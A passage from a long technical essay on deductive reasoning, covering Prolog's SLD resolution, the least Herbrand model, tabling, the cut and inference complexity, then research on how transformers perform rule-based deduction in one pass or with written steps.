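| 10 | `parent(cal,dee)` | 3, after 1 and 2 fail | empty | Empty goal. The query succeeds. |

The proof consists of steps 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 are detours, which Prolog takes because the shorter ancestor rule comes first in the program.

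All the derivations for a query together form its *search tree*. Each branching is a choice between clauses:

```
ancestor(ann,dee)
├─ 4: parent(ann,dee)                                fails
└─ 5: parent(ann,Z2), ancestor(Z2,dee)
   └─ 1: ancestor(bob,dee)
      ├─ 4: parent(bob,dee)                          fails
      └─ 5: parent(bob,Z4), ancestor(Z4,dee)
         └─ 2: ancestor(cal,dee)
            ├─ 4: parent(cal,dee)
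            │  └─ 3: empty goal                      succeeds
            └─ 5: parent(cal,Z6), ancestor(Z6,dee)
               └─ 3: ancestor(dee,dee)
                  ├─ 4: parent(dee,dee)              fails
                  └─ 5: parent(dee,Z8), ancestor(Z8,dee)   fails
```

Prolog stops at the first success. If the user asks for another solution, Prolog backtracks into the lowest part of the tree, searches for a path from Dee back to Dee, finds none and returns "false".

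A query can leave either argument open, so the same program also finds ancestors. For `?- ancestor(W,dee).`, Prolog first finds Cal using clause 4, then Ann and Bob using clause 5, which it applies to the parent facts from the top. *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (Kowalski, 1979) lists this choice of which argument to leave open as one difference between Horn clause procedures and conventional ones, in which the programmer fixes which arguments are inputs and which are outputs.

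### Why each step preserves truth

SLD resolution is sound because, at each step, if every atom in the new goal is true, then every atom in the old goal is true under θ. The clause A :- B₁, …, Bₙ holds for all values of its variables, so if B₁θ, …, Bₙθ are all true, Aθ is true too. Aθ is the same atom as Aₖθ, because θ unifies A and Aₖ. The other atoms of the old goal reappear in the new one with θ applied. A successful derivation ends with the empty goal, which contains no atom that could be false, so applying this reasoning to each step in reverse shows that the query is true under the substitutions made along the way.

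The argument depends on θ being a real unifier, so a Prolog system without the occurs check can derive something that doesn't follow from its rules.

### The least Herbrand model

Completeness is harder to prove, because logical consequence refers to every possible situation. For Horn clauses, it is enough to look at one, called the least Herbrand model after the French logician Jacques Herbrand.

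A *ground* atom has no variables. The family program has four names and two relations, each with two arguments, so it has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 ground atoms. Any set of them describes a situation in which exactly those atoms are true. There are 2³² such sets, or about 4.3 billion. A set is a *Herbrand model* of the program if all five clauses are true in it.

The set of all 32 atoms is a model, in which everyone is everyone's parent and ancestor. A much smaller model contains only the three parent facts and the six expected ancestor atoms. Adding `ancestor(dee,dee)` to those nine gives another model, since no clause rules out Dee being her own ancestor. The original nine atoms belong to every model, and they form the *least Herbrand model*, the intersection of all the Herbrand models.

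The intersection is itself a model because each clause has a single conclusion. If a rule's conditions are in the intersection, they are in every model, so its conclusion is also in every model and therefore in the intersection. If a clause has two alternative conclusions, the intersection may not be a model. Suppose the only premise is that Art is Bob's mother or Bob's father. One model contains only the atom that Art is Bob's mother, and another contains only the atom that Art is Bob's father. Their intersection is empty, and the empty set does not satisfy the premise.

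### Forward chaining

*Forward chaining* can also build the least model, working upwards from the facts. It starts with an empty set and, in each round, adds every conclusion whose conditions are already in the set. Facts have no conditions, so they enter in the first round.

| Round | New atoms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the three parent facts | 3 |
| 2 | `ancestor(ann,bob)`, `ancestor(bob,cal)`, `ancestor(cal,dee)` | 6 |
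| 3 | `ancestor(ann,cal)`, `ancestor(bob,dee)` | 8 |
| 4 | `ancestor(ann,dee)` | 9 |
| 5 | none | 9 |

*Proof depth* is the number of rule applications on a proof's longest branch. An atom's round is one more than the depth of its shallowest proof. The proof that Ann is an ancestor of Dee applies a rule three times, so the atom appears in round 4.

Prolog works in the opposite direction, from the query to the facts, which is called *backward chaining*. Either direction can waste effort. In Kowalski's example, the problem is to show that Zeus is a grandparent of Harmonia. Forward chaining also derives the unhelpful facts that Hera is a parent of Ares and that Zeus is male. Backward chaining wastes effort looking for someone whose mother is Zeus.

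Forward chaining may never stop if the program contains compound terms. Given the clauses `num(0).` and `num(s(X)) :- num(X).`, where `s(X)` means the number after `X`, forward chaining adds a number in every round forever, while Prolog proves `num(s(s(0)))` in three steps.

### The central theorem

For a program of definite clauses and a ground atom A, these three statements are equivalent:

- A is a logical consequence of the program.
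- A is in the least Herbrand model of the program.
- There is an SLD proof of A from the program.

Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski described this meaning of Horn clause programs in 1976. Apt and van Emden later proved the equivalence with a method based on the rounds of forward chaining. They credit Robert Hill with the first completeness proof.

If A has an SLD proof, it is a consequence, by soundness, and a consequence is true in every model, including the least one. We still have to show that every atom in the least model has an SLD proof. Each such atom appears after finitely many rounds, because a rule has only finitely many conditions. An atom in round 1 is an instance of a fact, so its proof takes one step. An atom in a later round is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions appeared earlier. If those conditions have proofs, SLD resolution can apply the rule and then run their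 proofs one after another. This argument uses particular names in place of variables, so Apt and van Emden also show that any proof with particular names carries over to one that keeps the variables as general as possible.

If a query follows from the program, its search tree contains a successful derivation whichever atom the procedure selects at each step. A procedure can therefore use one fixed rule for selecting atoms, as Prolog does, and search only among clauses. But the choice of rule can make the tree much larger or smaller, and can even make a finite tree infinite.

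### Where Prolog's search departs from the theorem

Suppose a programmer swaps the two conditions of clause 5:

```
ancestor(X,Y) :- ancestor(Z,Y), parent(X,Z).
```

"And" doesn't depend on order, so this rule has the same meaning and the program has the same least model. The query `?- ancestor(dee,ann).` ought to return "false", because Dee has no children in the program. In the original version it does, as soon as Prolog fails to find a match for `parent(dee,Z)`. In the new version, clause 4 fails and the rewritten clause 5 produces these goals:

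```
ancestor(dee,ann)
ancestor(Z1,ann), parent(dee,Z1)
ancestor(Z2,ann), parent(Z1,Z2), parent(dee,Z1)
ancestor(Z3,ann), parent(Z2,Z3), parent(Z1,Z2), parent(dee,Z1)
...
```

At each line, Prolog first tries clause 4 and finds that Ann has no parent in the program. It then applies clause 5 again. The leftmost atom is always another question about Ann's ancestors, so Prolog never reaches the atom `parent(dee,Z1)`, which would decide the query. The query never returns an answer, and a real system eventually runs out of memory.

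Prolog misses no proof here, because Dee is not an ancestor of Ann. Putting the rewritten rule above clause 4, however, does make Prolog miss proofs. For `?- ancestor(ann,dee).`, it keeps applying the recursive rule and never tries clause 4, although the search tree contains a proof.

Prolog misses it because it searches *depth-first*, following each branch to its end before starting the next. If a branch is infinite, Prolog never reaches the later ones. *Breadth-first* search extends all branches by one step at a time. Apt and van Emden point out that it finds a proof whenever one exists, provided that each goal matches only finitely many clauses. However, it has to store all the open branches, while depth-first search stores only the current one and a record of untried clauses. Breadth-first search would not help with `ancestor(dee,ann)` either, because the tree for the rewritten program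 is infinite and contains no success.

Kowalski's equation "algorithm = logic + control" describes this gap between the clauses and the strategy for using them. Kowalski limited control to strategies that don't change the meaning, so two algorithms with the same logic solve the same problems with the same results. He also treated the conditions of a clause as a set, which a system may work through in any order or in parallel, whereas Prolog treats them as a sequence. The two versions of the ancestor program have the same logic and run under the same control, yet one returns "false" and the other returns nothing. SWI-Prolog's developers write that SLD resolution is "not declarative", because it may not terminate and its speed depends heavily on order.

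A better control strategy can't always make a poor description efficient. Kowalski's example defines y as the sorted form of x if y is a permutation of x and y is in order. He found no control strategy that makes this definition efficient, and a list of ten different items has 3,628,800 permutations. The definition behind quicksort, which splits the list around its first element and sorts the two parts, runs efficiently even with the simplest control strategy.

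### Tabling

Many Prolog systems offer another control strategy, *tabling*. The programmer adds a line such as `:- table ancestor/2.`, where 2 is the number of arguments, and the system keeps a table of answers for each different ancestor goal. If the same goal comes up again while the system is still working on it, the system suspends the repeated goal instead of starting over, and resumes it with answers from the table as they arrive. Goals count as the same if they differ only in the names of their variables.

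With tabling, the rewritten program handles `?- ancestor(dee,ann).` correctly. Clause 4 fails, and clause 5 leads to the new goal `ancestor(Z1,ann)`, so the system opens a second table. Clause 4 fails there too, and clause 5 leads to `ancestor(Z2,ann)`. This is the same goal with a renamed variable, so the system suspends it. No clauses remain, so the second table is complete and empty, and the query returns "false". For `?- ancestor(W,dee).`, clause 4 first adds Cal to the table. Passing Cal to the suspended goal yields Bob, passing Bob yields Ann, and passing Ann yields nothing new.

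*tabling.doc*, the tabling chapter of the SWI-Prolog manual, uses railway connections as an example. X connects to Y if Y connects to X, or if X connects to some Z that connects to Y. Plain Prolog loops on these rules, but with tabling the program lists every city reachable from Amsterdam. Tabling builds tables only for cities that the search reaches, whereas forward chaining would also derive connections in Japan if the program contained the Japanese network.

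Tables also avoid repeated work. The same chapter gives a program for Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The program recomputes the same numbers many times and takes 0.4 seconds to find the 30th. With the table line, it takes 1 millisecond for the 30th and 13 milliseconds for the 1,000th. A handwritten version that counts upwards is about 25 times faster than the tabled one, because it has no tables to maintain. Tables also take up memory, and they can go out of date if the program's facts change.

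The method is guaranteed to terminate with correct answers only if the program is *pure*, without side effects or cuts, and the terms in the computation stay below some fixed size. The size condition fails if a query asks for the route between two cities, as well as whether they are connected, and the network has a loop. There are then infinitely many routes, and the system adds each new one to the table until memory runs out. To avoid this, SWI-Prolog lets the programmer keep only the shortest route for each pair of cities. Picat's *Tabling* gives the same size condition for a graph program whose recursive rule, like the rewritten clause 5, begins with the relation it defines.

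### The cut

Programmers can also control the search from inside a program with the *cut*, written `!`, a condition that always succeeds. When Prolog passes it, it discards the untried clauses for the atom that called the rule, along with any untried alternatives for the conditions to the left of the cut. This saves time when the programmer knows that searching them would be useless.

A misplaced cut can make Prolog miss answers. Suppose clause 4 becomes `ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y), !.` The query `?- ancestor(ann,W).` now returns only Bob and omits Dee, because the cut stops Prolog from trying clause 5 once clause 4 succeeds. But `?- ancestor(ann,dee).` still returns "true", because clause 4 fails before Prolog reaches the cut, so Prolog goes on to clause 5.

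A cut only removes branches, so it can't make a false conclusion follow from true clauses. It can, however, tempt a programmer to write clauses that are false on their own. These two are meant to find the larger of two numbers:

```
max(X,Y,Y) :- X =< Y, !.
max(X,Y,X).
```

For `?- max(1,2,M).` Prolog returns 2, and the cut in the first clause stops it from trying the second. Read as logic, though, the second clause means that the first of any two numbers is the larger. The query `?- max(1,2,1).` doesn't match the first clause, so Prolog never reaches the cut, goes on to the second clause and wrongly returns "true". Adding the condition `X > Y` to the second clause corrects this.

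Cuts also interfere with tabling. According to the SWI-Prolog manual, a cut that interrupts a tabled goal may leave its table incomplete, so later queries for the same goal may miss answers.

### What inference costs

How long it takes to decide whether an atom follows depends on what the clauses may contain.

| Clauses | Cost |
|---|---|
| Propositional (no variables), e.g. `wet :- rain.` | Linear in the size of the program |
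| Datalog (variables but no compound terms) | Polynomial in the number of facts, if the rules are fixed |
| Definite clauses with compound terms | No procedure always gives an answer |

For propositional clauses, the simplest forward chaining checks every rule in every round. Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, shows that this takes polynomial time and cites a linear-time method that Dowling and Gallier published in 1984. A procedure can achieve linear time by keeping a count of unproved conditions for each rule. When it proves an atom, it lowers the count of every rule that has the atom as a condition, and when a count reaches zero, it adds that rule's conclusion. It therefore handles each condition only once. Deciding whether an atom follows from the clauses is still as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, in the sense that every such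 problem can be translated into it.

*Datalog* is Prolog without compound terms, and the ancestor program is an example. A Datalog program has finitely many names and cannot build new ones, so it has finitely many ground atoms and forward chaining must stop. One can replace each rule with all its ground instances and use the propositional method. With N names, a rule with m variables has Nᵐ instances, so for 1,000 people clause 4 has a million and clause 5 has a billion. If the rules stay the same as facts are added, the running time grows polynomially. If the rules can grow too, so can m, and Krötzsch proves that no polynomial-time method exists for this case.

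The rewritten ancestor program is in Datalog, so there is a procedure that always terminates on it. The infinite loop comes entirely from Prolog's control. In exchange for this guarantee, Datalog is less expressive. Its conclusions stay true when facts are added, so, as Krötzsch notes, no Datalog program can test whether the number of items in a database is even.

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) cites Tärnlund's 1977 result that Horn clauses with compound terms can express any computation. A term can record the full state of a machine, and each rule can describe one of its moves, so that a particular atom follows from the program exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every machine whether it halts, so no procedure can decide for every program and atom whether the atom follows. Breadth-first search eventually finds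 a proof if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever, and no control strategy can prevent this for all programs.

### True rules, a correct implementation and enough time

Every answer that SLD resolution derives from a program follows from the program's clauses, and breadth-first search eventually proves every ground atom that follows from them. Both guarantees hold for programs of any length and proofs of any depth.

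Prolog can reach a false conclusion by valid steps if one of the program's clauses is false. Suppose someone mistakenly adds `parent(dee,ann).` to the family program. Prolog then proves `ancestor(ann,ann)`, which means that Ann is her own ancestor, by going from Ann to Bob, Cal and Dee and back to Ann.

The theorem also applies to a mathematical procedure, not to the software that implements it. Debian counts 387,503 lines of C in its package of SWI-Prolog 9.0.4. An error in that code could produce a wrong answer, as deliberately leaving out the occurs check sometimes does.

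Finally, a proof may take longer to find than anyone can wait. With the mistaken fact in place, the query `?- ancestor(ann,eve).` never returns, even in the original program, because the search keeps going through the same four people looking for a parent of Eve. A user waiting for an answer cannot tell whether the search will never end or only needs another minute.

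## How a transformer derives an answer from rules

Prolog builds a derivation in steps, each matching one goal with one clause. A transformer has no such built-in step. If it chains rules, it does so either within a single pass through its layers or across the tokens it writes. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, call these *vertical* and *horizontal* reasoning.

### One pass or many

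Suppose a model has read the family program in English and must immediately answer whether Ann is an ancestor of Dee. One method is to work upwards from Dee. A layer finds the sentence that names Dee's parent, Cal, and adds a representation of Cal to the list of numbers for the question's last token. A later layer uses Cal to find Bob, and another uses Bob to find Ann, the name in the question. Heads in the same layer all receive the same input and cannot use each other's results, so this method needs at least one layer for each parent-child link between Ann and Dee.

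A faster method spreads the work over several tokens. In one layer, the model can add Bob's parent, Ann, to the numbers for the sentence about Bob and Cal, and Cal's parent, Bob, to the numbers for the sentence about Cal and Dee. These numbers now link Ann to Cal and Bob to Dee. In the next layer, the model can look up Bob's parent and link Ann to Dee. Each further layer can double the length of the links, so in principle ten layers cover a line of 1,024 generations.

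Doubling works here because the facts already list the parents, so each use of the longer ancestor rule depends on only one other ancestor statement. It works badly for a rule such as `c :- a, b.` when the model must derive both `a` and `b`. Joining rules in advance then means replacing `a` and `b` with the conditions of the rules that could prove them, in every combination. Three rules for each give nine joined rules, and the number can grow exponentially with further rounds. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) contrasts this with forward chaining, which avoids the growth but needs about one layer for each level of proof depth.

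A model that writes its steps can go from Cal to Bob to Ann in three sentences, each of which needs only the previous sentence and one new fact. A longer family line takes more sentences. The model feeds each token it writes back into its first layer, so a model with 32 layers that writes 500 tokens can work through up to 16,000 layers in succession.

### The limit on a single pass

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, gives a reason to think that no transformer can answer every Horn clause question in one pass.

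**A transformer that answers at once can only decide problems in the class TC0.** These are the problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve when the circuit's depth stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages numbers from all the tokens, and majority gates can do the counting this requires. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers does too.

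The result assumes that the model stores each number with limited precision, using bits in proportion to log *n* for an input of *n* tokens. The base-2 logarithm is about 10 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. Unlimited precision would make the model more powerful, but researchers widely consider it unrealistic. If the number of bits stays fixed regardless of input length, the model can do even less, because its circuits no longer need majority gates.

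P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Propositional Horn clause provability is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that an easy translation turns any other problem in P into a Horn clause question. If a transformer could decide all such questions in one pass, every problem in P would therefore be in TC0.

Complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. If the belief is correct, every transformer that answers at once gets some Horn clause questions wrong once they are long enough, whatever its parameter values.

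Ancestor queries are easier than Horn clause questions in general, but they probably meet the same limit. Answering one means determining whether a path of arrows leads from one point in a network to another. This problem is complete for NL, the class of problems inside P that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, note that a transformer cannot solve it in one pass unless TC0 contains all of NL. Because of doubling, however, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

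These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but a real model accepts only a fixed maximum number of tokens, such as the 256,000 that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. Only finitely many questions fit within such a limit, so a large enough circuit could store all the answers in a table. The theorems therefore cannot show that a particular model fails on any question within its limit.

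They do show how the required resources grow. Storing every answer in a table soon becomes impossible, since Maltoni and Ferrara count about 469 billion problems of a single type with only five rules each. If TC0 is smaller than P, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need layers whose width grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem to solve the hardest cases. Adding layers takes fewer resources, and a model with 100 layers has room in principle for forward chaining to a depth of roughly 100. The objection also applies to Prolog, whose completeness theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no actual computer has.

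### Why written steps remove the limit

Merrill and Sabharwal found that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens before it answers depends on how many it may write. This table combines their results with others in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Written tokens for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Only problems in TC0 |
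| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can decide, and nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything any computer can decide |

The fourth row removes the obstacle for propositional Horn clauses. Each pass takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes cannot decide anything outside P. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that polynomially many passes are also enough for everything in P, because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape with a moving head. Each token the transformer writes records one move of the machine. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

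The lookup has to match positions exactly, which is awkward because attention averages instead of adding. At token *i* it yields the position divided by *i*, so the same position gives different numbers at different tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with normalization, which transformers already contain. They turn a position *x* into the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) and scale it to length 1, which gives the same result even if every entry was first divided by *i*. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the positions are equal. For positions 3 and 2 it is 0.99, so the proof assumes an idealized attention that puts all its weight on the best match, along with small changes to the standard design. Jiang and colleagues have since proved, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of written tokens has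 no limit.

With forward chaining, a model can write one line for each atom it derives, so a propositional program with 30 atoms needs at most 30 lines. No fixed number of steps is enough for all programs whose definite clauses contain compound terms, so these belong in the last row of the table. A transformer's derivation from such a program may never finish, just like Prolog's.

A polynomial number of steps can still be too many to be practical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² is a million, about 16 times the 64,000 tokens that Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed most of their models. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model that many times is probably intractable in practice.

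Many short chains of thought are no substitute for one long derivation. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) studies a problem close to the ancestor query. A point in a network is connected to exactly one of two others, and the model must find which one. A single chain of thought of polynomial length is enough to solve this. If a standard conjecture about TC0 holds, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing on the hardest cases. This is because majority gates can take the vote, so the whole procedure stays within TC0.

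### Expressing a procedure and learning it

These theorems show what a transformer can compute with suitable parameters. Training may never find those parameters.

Maltoni and Ferrara ran into this with a very simple kind of deduction. Each of their problems lists five rules between letters and asks whether another rule follows from them. For example, C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E together imply A→F. The chains of rules have one to five steps and never branch. A six-layer model has enough depth to follow such a chain internally, but when they trained one on 150,000 problems with only the final answer, 1 or 0, it learned the training problems almost perfectly and did little better than guessing on new ones.

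In an earlier version of the task, a much smaller model did succeed without written steps, but it used a shortcut. The problems whose answer was "no" always contained one more letter than the others, and the model had learned to count distinct letters.

Maltoni and Ferrara then included the chain in the training examples, so that for the problem above the model learned to write A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F and then 1. A model with two layers, one attention head per layer and only 144,384 parameters now solved about 100% of new problems after training on 3,072 examples. But only about a fifth of the training runs reached that accuracy within 250 passes through the data. The runs differed in their random starting parameters or their training examples, which shows how much learning can depend on chance even when the model is capable of the task.

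### Deeper models and longer proofs

Vompa and Tammet investigated whether a model can learn to do in one pass the reasoning it can do by writing out steps, and how many layers that takes. Their problems consist of propositional facts and rules, so they have no variables and need no unification. The training problems had up to 30 atoms, rules with one to three conditions, and proof depths up to 6. When the answer is "not provable", depth means the number of rounds forward chaining needs to derive everything that follows from the facts and rules.

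They took three measures to make the models learn the rules:

- They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. In the original problems the number of rules predicted the answer to some extent, with a correlation of 0.28. In the combined set the correlation was 0.02.
- They let every token of the problem draw on all the others, so that a rule could also use a fact that comes after it.
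- They trained each model on two tasks together, giving the answer at once and writing out a forward-chaining derivation first. The model could not see one output while it produced the other.

Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8 to 128 layers on problems with randomly chosen facts and rules. They also tested the models on problems built differently, with atoms arranged in levels and extra rules as distractors. The table gives the models' accuracy on this second kind of problem, in percent, for problems with up to 30 atoms.

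| Layers | Depth 0–6, at once | Depth 0–6, written steps | Depth 7–12, at once | Depth 7–12, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

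Once models have 48 or more layers, immediate answers stay within one percentage point of written derivations at every trained depth, up to 6. At depths not seen in training, written derivations keep an advantage, but it shrinks from 24 points at 8 layers to 5 points at 128. The 96-layer model did worse at these depths than the 64-layer one, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Writing out the steps did not always improve accuracy. On randomly built problems with up to 60 atoms and depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer model scored 88.9% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it wrote out the steps. With up to 30 atoms, it scored 99.4% with written steps at the same depths, so larger problems reduced the accuracy of written derivations more than longer proofs did.

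The extra layers helped only with the joint training. Without written derivations in the training data, immediate answers on the same test up to depth 6 scored 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. Making the model wider helped less than adding layers. With 16 attention heads per layer instead of 4, the 8-layer model improved from 85.7% to 90.6%, well short of the 24-layer model's score.

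Vompa and Tammet also measured an 8-layer model's confidence in the correct answer after each layer. When every rule had one condition, the confidence settled after about log₂ *d* layers for a proof of depth *d* (3 layers for depth 6), which fits the doubling method. When every rule had three conditions, it settled after about *d* layers, which fits forward chaining. In deeper models, the internal states at the individual atoms showed more and more clearly whether each atom was provable, as expected if the model derives intermediate results before the answer.

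It is unclear why the models needed so many layers. Forward chaining to depth 6 should take about 6 layers, yet on the test in the table the gap stayed closed only from 48 layers on. Vompa and Tammet suspect that the models learned something between the two methods. Their models also had an advantage over ordinary language models, because the input marked every token as part of a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the question.

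### Inside small trained models

Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model is small enough for them to trace its whole procedure. Its main component is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head predicts "B". This takes two layers. The first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "B" also records that "A" came before it. In the second layer, the later "A" produces a query that matches this record, and the head copies "B".

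The model uses such heads to extend its chain. After it has written "A→", the second layer finds the given rule that begins with A and copies its conclusion, B. After the comma that follows "A→B", the same layer searches for a rule that begins with B and writes B again to start the next step. At the end, the model checks whether the last letter of the question appears as a conclusion in the chain. Across 4,096 new problems, the heads put on average 99.2% of their attention on the correct rule when completing a step and 99.8% when starting the next one. Attention looks things up by similarity, but here it comes very close to exact matching.

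This involves much less than SLD resolution. The letters are constants, so there are no variables to bind. At most one rule applies to the current letter, so the model never has to backtrack.

In 2024 Brinkmann and colleagues analysed a model that finds paths in trees. Its input is a shuffled list of the parent-child links of a tree with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children, together with a target leaf. The model writes the path from the root to that leaf. The tree may fork at the root, and only the target determines which branch is right, so the model has to trace the path backwards internally from the target before it writes the first node.

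Brinkmann and colleagues found that their transformer climbs one level of the tree per layer. At the last token of the input, one layer looks up the target's parent, the next layer looks up that node's parent, and so on. The model had only six layers, while paths could have up to 15 links. For paths too long to climb this way, it works out several partial paths in parallel, stores them at tokens whose own content it no longer needs, and joins them in the last layers. How it joins them is still unexplained.

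Maltoni and Ferrara reproduced the result after removing a flaw in the data that gave away part of the answer, and their six-layer model solved 99.9% of the problems. A two-layer model trained on the same task solved only 54%. When they reversed the task, so that the model wrote the path from the target up to the root, the two-layer model reached 99.7% after two passes through the data. Each step up has only one possible result, so the model can find it with a single lookup. Written steps help a shallow model only if each one follows easily from the text before it.

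Writing out the path still helps the deeper model learn, even though the model has to find the whole path before it outputs the first token. Maltoni and Ferrara observed that the model first learned to predict short paths and the last nodes, which lie close to the target, and then learned harder cases. When they trained it to output only whether the target is reachable, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%.

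### Inside large pretrained models

A model trained on one puzzle may work differently from one trained on ordinary text. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) examined three pretrained models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B (the number is the size in billions of parameters). A typical problem reads: "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" After four or six worked examples, the models write a short proof and an answer. On a version with only "or", Mistral-7B got both right in about 70% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in about 83%. Gemma-2-27B scored 86% on the full version, which also includes "and".

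To find the parts that matter, the researchers changed the question from C to E, which calls for a different rule and a different fact. They then copied internal states from one run into the other and measured how far the model's first written token shifted towards the other answer. In Gemma-2-9B they found four groups of attention heads, listed here by their position in the stack of layers:

1. Heads that locate the rule the question is about. One of them, in layer 19, puts more than 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
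2. Heads that carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. Heads that use it to find the relevant facts.
4. Heads that select the answer. One of them, in layer 30, puts about 80% of its attention on the correct first word of the proof.

The circuit has 13 heads. When the researchers froze all the other heads at their values from the altered prompt, the model kept 94% of its original preference for the right answer. Removing any one group of heads from the circuit destroyed most of that preference. The circuit goes from the question to a rule and then from the rule to the facts, which resembles backward chaining. Most of this work starts only when the model reaches the question. By contrast, small three-layer models that the researchers trained on the task had already worked out part of the answer by the second layer.

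*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of inference. It focuses on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and also includes Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A problem might state that A is true, B is false and C is "not A or not B", and ask for C. The model has to answer immediately. When the facts came first, the two Qwen3 models got about 87% right, and the other two about 64% and 65%.

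For each layer, Chen and colleagues replaced the signal from one part of the prompt with an average and measured how much this harmed the model's output. Removing the facts did the most harm in the early layers, removing the logical expression in the middle layers, and removing the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. In the middle layers, each variable in the expression picks up its truth value from the fact that states it, a form of variable binding. They analysed only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after they changed a fact. For Mistral-7B with the facts first, that was 35% of the problems, so the findings do not explain its many errors.

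Each problem in Hong's study needs only one rule application, and those in Chen's study need one or two. Proving that Ann is an ancestor of Dee takes three. Neither study can therefore show whether a large model carries out a long derivation layer by layer, as the small tree-climbing model does.

Vompa and Tammet's tests suggest that models of this generation can derive little in one pass. They gave their logic problems to several open models of about 30 billion parameters, with no further training. On the problems arranged in levels, immediate answers were no better than guessing from depth 2 onwards. When it could write out its steps, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed above 90% accuracy at depths up to 6.

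## Generalising to new names, longer chains and other question forms

A procedure generalises if it solves problems that differ from those used to build or train it. A new logic problem can mention unfamiliar names, need a longer chain of steps, come from a different mix of problems, or ask about a relation in the opposite direction. Prolog's design lets it handle all four cases, within limits of time, search order and arithmetic.

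| Change in the problem | What happens in Prolog |
|---|---|
| New names | The rule `ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).` applies to any terms, including compound ones such as `monarch(spain)`. Giving everyone in a program a different name changes nothing in a proof except the names. |
| Longer chains | The same two ancestor rules cover three generations or three hundred, as long as time and memory last and the search avoids infinite branches. |
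| A different mix of problems | The soundness proof covers every program. The mix affects only the running time. |
| The opposite question | `parent(X,cal)` and `parent(bob,Y)` both match the fact `parent(bob,cal)`. |

For a neural network, only experiments can settle how far each kind of generalisation goes.

### Learning to answer from rules in English

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers to answer questions about rules written in English. Each problem had up to 16 facts, such as "Alan is blue", and up to nine rules, such as "Big people are rough". The model had to classify a further statement directly as true or false. A program generated the problems and worked out the answers by forward chaining, treating any statement that did not follow as false.

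The researchers trained five copies of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, each on problems up to a different proof depth. The table shows each copy's accuracy on deep questions, in percent.

| Greatest depth in training | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

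The model trained on problems up to depth 3 did almost as well at depth 5 as the model trained at that depth. The models trained on the shallowest problems did far worse than guessing. The depth-0 model had learned to answer "false" unless the statement appeared in the text, but most of the deep questions were about provable statements, so the correct answer was "true".

Clark and colleagues then tested the models on two sets of rules that people had written independently, one about which birds can fly and one about electrical circuits. Nearly all the vocabulary was new to the models. Models trained to depth 1 or more scored at least 97.5% on the bird problems. On the largest circuit problem, the model with the deepest training scored only 76.7%, while the one trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Most of the errors involved a kind of false statement that the problem generator had rarely produced.

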